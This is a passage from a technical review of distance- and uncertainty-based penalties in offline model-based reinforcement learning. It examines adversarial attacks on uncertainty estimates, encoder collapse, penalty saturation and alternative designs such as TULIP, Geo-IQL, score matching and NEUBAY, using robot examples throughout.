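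Adversarial training teaches a classifier with images altered to cause mistakes. It makes the classifier's output less sensitive to small changes, much as an upper Lipschitz bound does, but it does not aim to preserve distances. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, measured how well the entropy of six adversarially trained classifiers separated CIFAR-10 images from images of ten unfamiliar classes in CIFAR-100.

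Before optimization, the six AUROCs were between 0.816 and 0.840. With changes of up to 8, five fell to between 0.642 and 0.676, and the sixth, which had been the highest, fell to 0.348. When the novel images were handwritten digits, that same classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.943 to 0.914. AUROC on unaltered images therefore did not predict which classifier's would fall least under optimization, and the size of the fall depended on the kind of novel image.

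The drop can be even larger without special training. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested softmax confidence, the highest probability a classifier gives to any class. Low confidence identified unaltered CIFAR-100 images as novel with an AUROC of 0.853. But it identified images altered to cause errors with an AUROC of only 0.023, because the altered images almost always got higher confidence than the originals.

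The Mahalanobis distance, the Gaussian distance described earlier, reached 0.88 on the same altered images. This result may not carry over to distance-based penalties, because the optimizer in that test altered the images only to change the predictions, while training a policy against a distance penalty also rewards keeping the distance small.

Newer and more elaborate models have similar problems. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that learns to match images with text. Changes of at most one brightness level lowered both its accuracy and its uncertainty on most of 16 datasets. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) report that optimized inputs were very effective at manipulating the uncertainty of Bayesian models, which average their predictions over many plausible sets of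 parameters. Some earlier studies had suggested that this averaging makes the models naturally resistant.

These experiments don't show how often a policy would find such inputs. The searches could adjust every pixel separately, which a robot can't do, but only by tiny amounts. A robot can change the whole scene by driving somewhere else. So whether an estimate withstands tiny pixel changes doesn't show whether it will work at the states a robot can reach, such as the wet warehouse floor.

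### Does an upper bound encourage collapse?

The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues suggests that making a model less sensitive to small changes, as an upper Lipschitz bound does, can have a drawback. They altered handwritten digits so that people would read them as different digits. In one set of images, they changed only a few pixels, and people accepted the new digit in 55% of cases. They then checked how often several classifiers agreed with the new human label.

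An ordinary classifier agreed on 54% of the successful alterations. A classifier designed to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed on only 38%, and an adversarially trained one on 27%. All of them were 99% accurate on unaltered digits. But two other robust classifiers agreed on 56% and 58%, slightly more than the ordinary one. In a second set of images, which limited how much each pixel could change, the ordinary classifier missed every successful alteration and the robust ones missed nearly all of them. The results therefore show only that some kinds of robustness reduce agreement on successful alterations.

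Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the result to classifiers whose predictions are mathematically guaranteed to stay constant under small changes to the input. They found changes within the guaranteed range that led people to assign the image to a different class. If the correct answer changes within that range, the guarantee itself forces an error.

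An upper bound on an encoder is less restrictive, because it limits how fast the features change without requiring anything to stay constant. An encoder that copies its input satisfies an upper bound of 1 and loses no information, but a constant encoder also satisfies that bound. Jacobsen and colleagues note that a linear map's sensitivity depends on its largest singular value, while its loss of information depends on its smallest singular value and its null space. These can vary independently, so an upper bound alone doesn't cause or prevent collapse.

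The 2019 finding carries over when a small change in state has a large consequence. Suppose a walking robot's foot clears a step at one height but hits it 2 cm lower, and the robot's true forward speed drops from 1 to 0. The data contain only successful steps, and the model correctly predicts 1 for them. If the upper bounds on the encoder and the later layers limit the change in the prediction to 10 per meter, the model must predict at least 0.8 for the lower foot, an error of at least 0.8.

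The upper bound also keeps the penalty small at that state. With $L_2 = 1$, the features of the two foot positions are at most 0.02 apart, so a distance penalty needs $\lambda \ge 40$ to be as large as the error. The encoder has not merged the two states. They really are close together, so a lower bound would not help much.

### When the distance does not measure consequences

If an encoder preserves every distance exactly, the penalty depends entirely on how we measure the distance between inputs. In the SNGP papers, this distance is meant to reflect meaning, but spectral normalization is based on distances between the vectors the network receives. Postels and colleagues list this dependence on an input metric as a general drawback of distance-aware methods.

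Jacobsen and colleagues show that pixel distance can be misleading. They altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. Adding a pattern that people can hardly see produced an image at a distance of 24.3 from the original, while removing the ball, which left a strawberry as the main object, produced one at a distance of only 23.2. A perfectly distance-preserving encoder would therefore move the features slightly further for the pattern than for the missing ball.

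Lower-dimensional inputs can have the same problem. If a one-meter robot arm works just below a shelf, turning its shoulder by 0.01 radians raises the hand by about 1 cm, which may be enough to hit the shelf. Turning a round tool half a revolution about its own axis changes a joint angle by 3.14 radians but has no effect on the task. If both movements start from a recorded state and lead outside the data, a joint-angle penalty is 314 times as large for the harmless movement. If the collision produces a reward error of 1, covering it requires $\lambda = 100$, which gives the harmless turn a penalty of 314.

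An optimizer makes this worse because it searches for the largest overestimate per unit of penalty. Even if distance predicts error well across most states, optimization pushes the policy toward movements like the one at the shoulder. We could rescale each joint angle by how much it matters, but that can depend on where the arm is, since the same shoulder movement is harmless away from the shelf. A metric that reflected consequences everywhere would require knowledge of the dynamics at novel states, which the model lacks.

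### When the penalty stops growing

A Gaussian process's variance levels off far from the data when its kernel is stationary, as the usual bell-shaped kernel is. Stationary means that the similarity of two points depends only on the difference between them. The variance without any data is then the same everywhere, and adding data can only reduce it.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the model wrongly predicts a gain of $0.5y$, while the true reward falls by $y^2$. Suppose the encoder now preserves $y$ exactly. With one training feature at $y = 0$, a prior variance of 1 and $\lambda = 5$, the Gaussian process penalty is

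$$5\left(1 - e^{-y^2/2}\right).$$

The table compares it with the penalty $2.5y^2$, which uses the squared distance to the data, as Suh and colleagues do.

| $y$ | Predicted gain | Gaussian process penalty | Gain minus this penalty | Squared-distance penalty | Gain minus this penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.97 | −1.47 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
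| 2.54 | 1.27 | 4.80 | −3.53 | 16.1 | −14.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 250 | −245 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1,000 | −990 |

Under either penalty, a local search that starts at the data stops near $y = 0.1$, where the two penalties are almost equal, so a test close to the data would not distinguish them. Under the Gaussian process penalty, the penalized reward reaches its lowest point near $y = 2.54$ and then rises. Beyond $y = 10$, the gain is larger than any penalty the Gaussian process can give. At $y = 20$, the policy appears to gain 5, but the true reward has fallen by 400.

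The encoder works perfectly in this example, so it doesn't cause the failure. Increasing $\lambda$ only moves the crossing point, $y = 2\lambda$. If $y$ can't exceed 100, $\lambda = 50$ is large enough to make every distant state unattractive, but no value of $\lambda$ is large enough when $y$ has no limit.

A bounded penalty is harmless if the error never exceeds the penalty's maximum. In MOPO's analysis with bounded rewards, the error is a total variation distance, which has a maximum. A Gaussian process variance scaled to reach that maximum can cover the error far from the data. The guarantee may require a large weight $\lambda$, such as the 99 in the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.99$. Saturation is therefore most dangerous when $\lambda$ is much smaller than required, or when the reward model can predict ever larger rewards outside the data.

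A penalty that keeps growing can still be too small. In a one-dimensional comparison, Suh and colleagues found that distance to the data, a Gaussian process and an ensemble all underestimated the true error to some degree.

### How a constraint can still help

These failures show that a distance constraint can't guarantee safety by itself, but it can still make a model harder to exploit. Suppose the encoder in the last example kept only a hundredth of any change in $y$. The Gaussian process penalty would never rise by more than 0.03 per unit of $y$, far less than the false gain of 0.5 per unit, so even the most cautious local search would leave the data immediately. If the encoder keeps more than about a sixth of the change, the penalty rises steeply enough to create a barrier. The policy must then pass through states with lower penalized reward to reach the distant states where the false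 gain exceeds the penalty.

A search that moves in small steps may never cross that barrier, but other searches might. Suh and colleagues compared two planners that used an ensemble penalty to swing up a pole on a cart. The gradient-based planner converged faster, but the one that sampled many candidate plans eventually did better. They think that the gradient-based planner got stuck in local minima and that the randomness of sampling helps a planner escape them. The same randomness could carry a planner across the barrier around the data.

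Whether the detour is worthwhile also depends on rollout length. If each step can raise $y$ by 1, a policy loses about 19 in total penalized reward before it reaches $y = 10$, and it doesn't recover this loss until step 19. In a shorter rollout, the detour isn't worthwhile unless the estimated value of the last state already includes the later gains. In a 100-step rollout, the gains are many times larger than the loss, but the policy still has to discover the detour, and every attempt that turns back early lowers the return.

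Physical limits, such as the end stops on a robot's joints or the walls of a warehouse, also rule out many of the states that a mathematical search could find. If the robot in the example can never get past $y = 8$, the distant reward does not matter. But during offline training, the learned dynamics model determines which states the policy can reach. An error like the false jump in the car experiment could take a policy over the barrier, even if the encoder preserves distances well.

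How much a constraint helps against collapse depends on whether its lower bound holds at the states the optimizer selects.

| Constraint | Effect on collapse at selected states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization on a plain network | Leaves it, and may make it worse | Limits stretching but not shrinking |
| Residual connections with spectral normalization at the usual coefficients | May reduce it | Preserves more information in tests, but guarantees no lower bound |
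| Two-sided gradient penalty | May reduce it | Acts only at the inputs used in training, and only on one direction at each |
| Proven bi-Lipschitz bounds with $L_1 > 0$ | Removes exact collapse and limits near-collapse | Holds at every input, but a small $L_1$ still permits strong shrinking |

A certified encoder with a large $L_1$ addresses feature collapse, but the penalty can still be too small at the states a policy selects. This is because none of these constraints removes saturation, which comes from the output layer, or corrects an unsuitable distance between inputs.

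## What other designs keep novel states from looking familiar?

Scoring novelty on the raw state and action avoids encoder collapse because the penalty doesn't use an encoder. This works for short lists of sensor readings but not well for camera images, where the distance between inputs is a poor measure of how different the states are. Methods for high-dimensional inputs therefore use features from earlier layers or measure how much the model's predictions change. Both can still miss differences that the network has discarded.

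### Earlier layers

A network discards information layer by layer, so an intermediate layer may still separate inputs that the last layer merges. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* proposes finding such a layer in an already trained classifier, which requires no retraining and no constraint on the encoder.

The method calculates two quantities at each layer. One measures neural collapse:

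$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_T}.$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the training features around their own class's mean, $\Sigma_T$ is their covariance around the overall mean, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the variances. NC1 is zero if every class's features have shrunk to a single point. The other quantity is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. The method picks the layer with the highest accuracy among those with NC1 above 0.2. It then compresses that layer's output and fits a Gaussian density to each class to compute the novelty score.

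In one test, the networks learned to classify handwritten digits, and images of clothing served as the novel inputs. For VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the AUROC rose from 0.93 at the final layer to 1.00 at the chosen layer. For ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.99 at the final layer, and neither the skip connection nor spectral normalization changed it. The VGG-16 result suggests that an earlier layer can hold information that the final layer has lost, though telling digits from clothing is an easy test.

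However, the method chooses the layer using only familiar inputs. Suppose the two clusters in the earlier example, centered at $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, each have a variance of 3 in both directions. NC1 is $6/15 = 0.4$ in the plane and $3/12 = 0.25$ for a layer that keeps only the horizontal coordinate, where the nearest-mean accuracy is still about 96%. This layer passes both checks, yet it gives $(3, 50)$ the same feature as the center of the right-hand cluster.

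The compression step can also remove the information that marks a state as new, because it keeps only the main patterns of variation in the training features. If every floor in the warehouse logs is dry, the features may hardly vary in the direction that would distinguish a wet floor from a dry one. Compression could then remove that direction even if the layer had kept it. The method also needs class labels, which the data for a dynamics model don't normally include. The paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

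*Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) combines several layers instead of choosing one. Its method, TULIP, attaches small classifiers at regular intervals along the network, each with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. The novelty score is a weighted sum of the classifiers' uncertainties. TULIP needs no novel data to set the weights. It labels held-out familiar images by how often the prediction changes from one classifier to the next, then fits the weights to those labels.

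The table shows the AUROC for detecting house numbers with residual networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers.

| Training images | Layers | Ordinary classifier | SNGP | TULIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.927 | 0.976 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | 101 | 0.922 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 | 152 | 0.928 | 0.847 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.859 | 0.900 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 | 101 | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.959 |
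| CIFAR-100 | 152 | 0.851 | 0.889 | 0.926 |

On CIFAR-10, SNGP did best with the shallowest network but got worse with depth. Benkert and colleagues attribute this to its distance bounds, which loosen exponentially as layers are added. But SNGP's classification accuracy also fell, from 95.0% to 90.5%, so the deeper versions may have trained badly. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC barely changed with depth.

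TULIP's theoretical guarantee can rule out exact collapse but not severe shrinking. It assumes that the first layer never gives two different inputs the same features. A weighted sum of the distances at all layers then equals some multiple $C$ of the input distance, but the proposition doesn't state that one $C$ works for every pair of inputs. In practice, TULIP doesn't constrain the first layer. Benkert and colleagues also found that early layers alone gave poor uncertainty estimates because they contain too much irrelevant detail. The combined estimate therefore depends on how the layers are weighted, and the only layer that detects wet floors could get a weight near zero.

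Benkert and colleagues also argue against preserving distances indiscriminately. Ideally, a classifier's features contain all the information in the image about the label and as little else as possible. A distance constraint forces the features to keep other information, so they conclude that it helps only when the preserved differences are relevant to the label. Consistent with this, spectral normalization improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 when they removed images at random but reduced it when they made many of the classes unbalanced.

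This argument is about predicting the labels in the dataset. An uncertainty penalty must also respond to differences that don't help predict those labels, such as the shine of a wet floor.

### Raw states and actions

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds a distance penalty to implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that learns values using only recorded actions. The resulting method, Geo-IQL, joins the normalized state and the action into one vector and scores its novelty as the average distance to the ten nearest recorded vectors. The 30% of recorded state-action pairs with the lowest scores get no penalty, and the penalty for the rest grows with the score. Including the action matters for the same reason as in Seo and colleagues' car experiment.

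On data from a simulated hopping robot, Geo-IQL averaged a score of 98.9 over five training runs and IQL averaged 80.1. IQL's runs varied so much that this gap is slightly less than twice its standard error. On two other simulated robots, the methods scored within 2 points of each other. Wanjari also trained policies on hospital records of sepsis patients. Geo-IQL matched the clinicians' final actions more often than IQL (86.4% to 75.0%), but matched their actions overall less often (64.2% to 68.7%). Neither figure measures whether patients would have done better.

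Geo-IQL's penalty has no encoder to collapse, but Geo-IQL calculates all its penalties before training and only for recorded state-action pairs, so it never scores a state that the policy selects. Wanjari proves that subtracting a large enough multiple of the distance to the data prevents overestimated values at new points, if the true and learned values change at limited rates. But every recorded pair is at distance zero from the data, so the proof concerns points that the algorithm doesn't penalize. The algorithm instead makes rare recorded actions less attractive, which may be useful but doesn't test a distance penalty against an optimizer.

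The planner by Suh and colleagues does score new states. It penalizes the smoothed distance, described earlier, from the raw state and action to the data. Computing that distance exactly requires going through the whole dataset every time, so they train a network to predict its gradient instead.

They start by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the recorded points, which spreads the data into a smooth distribution $p_\sigma$. The smoothed distance $d_\sigma$ and this distribution are related by

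$$d_\sigma(x)^2 = -\sigma^2 \log p_\sigma(x) + \text{constant}.$$

Moving towards higher probability therefore moves a plan closer to the data. The gradient $\nabla \log p_\sigma(x)$ is called the score, and learning it is called score matching. For each training example, the algorithm takes a recorded point $x_i$, adds noise to get $x$, and trains the network to predict $(x_i - x)/\sigma^2$, which points from $x$ back to $x_i$.

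This training task discourages collapse because the noise moves points in every direction. In the two-coordinate example, all the data lie at $y = 0$, so a dynamics model can ignore $y$ and still fit them. The score in the $y$ direction is $-y/\sigma^2$, which a network can't predict without keeping $y$. But training includes few points much further from the data than $\sigma$, so the network's output there may be wrong. Suh and colleagues reduce this problem by training with many noise levels and starting each plan with the largest.

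They learn the gradient directly because a penalty can be accurate while its slope is badly wrong. For example, an error of $0.01\cos(1000x)$ is never larger than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. A gradient-based planner follows the slope, so such an error could create false local minima.

In their most demanding simulated test, the state was a 32-by-32-pixel image of a dot that the planner had to move to a goal. The actions were also images, so a 15-step plan contained 15,360 adjustable numbers. The table compares each method's predicted cost for its plan with the plan's actual cost when executed. Lower costs are better.

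| Method | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score matching | 88 | 125 |
| No penalty | 0.8 | 1,862 |
| Ensemble penalty, gradient-based planner | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| Ensemble penalty, sampling-based planner | 2,245 | 2,902 |

Without a penalty, the planner exploited the cost calculation by predicting impossible images. The ensemble penalty kept predicted costs high, but neither planner found a good plan with it. Score matching produced a good plan whose actual cost was close to the prediction, which is direct evidence that a penalty on raw inputs can withstand an optimizer that can adjust every pixel of its actions.

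Camera images from a real warehouse would be much harder because they vary far more. The dot's position takes only two numbers to describe, and the dataset had 200,000 examples, so almost every realistic image was close to a recorded one. Score matching also learns to follow pixel distance, so it would still penalize new paint more than a wet floor.

The planner outscored MOPO on seven of nine standard datasets from simulated robots. But on one dataset from a two-legged walker, it scored 36.2, while a policy that only imitated the data scored 75.3. Suh and colleagues note that their penalty discourages all extrapolation, even when the model would have extrapolated correctly. Planning is also slow, at one to two seconds per iteration.

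### Predicted consequences

A penalty based on distances between raw inputs can be larger for a harmless movement than for a dangerous one, as in the example of the robot arm below the shelf. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) instead measures how much a change in the input affects the predicted next state. An encoder turns a state and action into a latent vector $z$, and a decoder predicts the next state from $z$.

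Let $J_D$ be the decoder's Jacobian. A small latent step $dz$ changes the prediction by $J_D\,dz$, which has length

$$\lVert J_D\,dz \rVert = \sqrt{dz^\top (J_D^\top J_D)\,dz}.$$

The matrix $J_D^\top J_D$ is called the pullback metric because it pulls distances between predictions back to the latent space. If the decoder multiplies the first latent coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, a step of 1 has length 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The distance between two latent vectors that are far apart is the length of the shortest path between them under this metric. The penalty depends on the distances to the five nearest recorded pairs.

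The decoder also predicts a noise level, and the full metric includes how fast that level changes, so paths are longer where it changes quickly. A version with several decoders averages their metrics to account for epistemic uncertainty.

Tennenholtz and Mannor trained policies with this penalty on nine datasets from simulated robots. The policies had higher returns than MOPO's on seven datasets, and higher returns than policies penalized by ordinary latent distance on eight. On one walker dataset, the average return was 1,269 with the new metric, 518 with MOPO and 312 with ordinary latent distance. They took MOPO's results from its original paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap. They also report clear gains in simulated driving. The method was about five times slower than using the decoder's variance, mostly because it searches for shortest paths.

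The metric can't detect a difference that the encoder has removed. If wet and dry floors have the same latent vector, the distance between them is zero whatever the decoder does. The metric can also miss a difference that the encoder has kept and that ordinary latent distance would detect. The output of a decoder trained only on dry floors may not depend on the latent direction that represents wetness, because using it never improved a prediction. If the predicted noise doesn't depend on it either, moving in that direction adds no length to the path, and the wet floor gets no penalty.

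The metric also depends on predicted rather than real consequences. If the decoder's training data contain no collisions, the movement that hits the shelf counts as a small change.

### Limiting the damage

Another approach is to accept that some novel states will look familiar and limit how wrong the model can be there. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* introduces NEUBAY, which removes the uncertainty penalty and trains the policy on rollouts that routinely last 64 to 512 steps. NEUBAY uses layer normalization in the dynamics model to control errors that build up over a rollout, and ends the rollout when ensemble disagreement passes a threshold.

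Layer normalization can help by limiting how far predicted states move. Before any learned rescaling, it gives a vector with $n$ entries a length of at most $\sqrt n$. If it acts on the last hidden layer, and the output layer predicts the change in state, then no predicted change can exceed some fixed size $B$, and the predicted state moves by at most $HB$ over $H$ steps. Without such a limit, a model that wrongly enlarges the state by 10% per step makes it almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

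Bounding the reward model's predictions would also help when the penalty levels off. In the earlier Gaussian process example, the maximum penalty was 5, so distant states would no longer be attractive if the reward model could never predict a gain above 4. But a bounded error can still do harm if it recurs at every step.

Normalization doesn't make novel states easier to recognize, and the rollout threshold doesn't help if the networks in the ensemble make the same wrong prediction.

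Long rollouts also reduce the overestimation that Sims and colleagues found in methods with short rollouts, as long as the model's predictions remain accurate. When a rollout ends after $H$ steps, training adds an estimate of the value of everything that follows, multiplied by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 100 in that value adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 37 after 100 steps and 0.6 after 512.

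Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading methods that use penalties or similar caution, and the paper reports that it achieved the best results so far on seven of them. These scores come from the whole design, including a policy that remembers past observations and can adapt after deployment.

The paper uses a choice between two actions to show why removing the penalty can help. One action gives a reward half the time, and the data contain no trials of the other. A large penalty makes the agent always choose the known action. Under NEUBAY's approach, the agent tries the unknown action briefly and keeps it if it yields more reward, so it loses little if the action is worse. In the warehouse, however, a single trial on the wet floor could damage the robot.

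The table compares what each design requires and whether anyone has optimized a policy or plan with it.

| Design | What it needs | Can encoder collapse defeat it? | Tested under policy optimization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic skip connections | A trained classifier and class labels | Yes, if the chosen layer or the compression drops the difference | No |
| TULIP | Class labels and extra classifiers at several layers | Yes, if the layers with substantial weight drop the difference | No |
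| Geo-IQL | States and actions with meaningful distances | No, it has no encoder | Only partly, because it scores recorded pairs and not the policy's own choices |
| Score matching | Inputs with meaningful distances, and a model that supplies gradients | No, but the learned gradient can be wrong far from the data | Yes, with planners, including on simple images |
| Pullback metric | An encoder, a next-state decoder and a search for shortest paths | Yes, and the decoder can hide further differences | Yes, on simulated robots and driving |
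| Layer normalization with long rollouts | An ensemble of dynamics models and a policy with memory | Yes, though normalization can limit the size of the errors | Yes, but without an uncertainty penalty |
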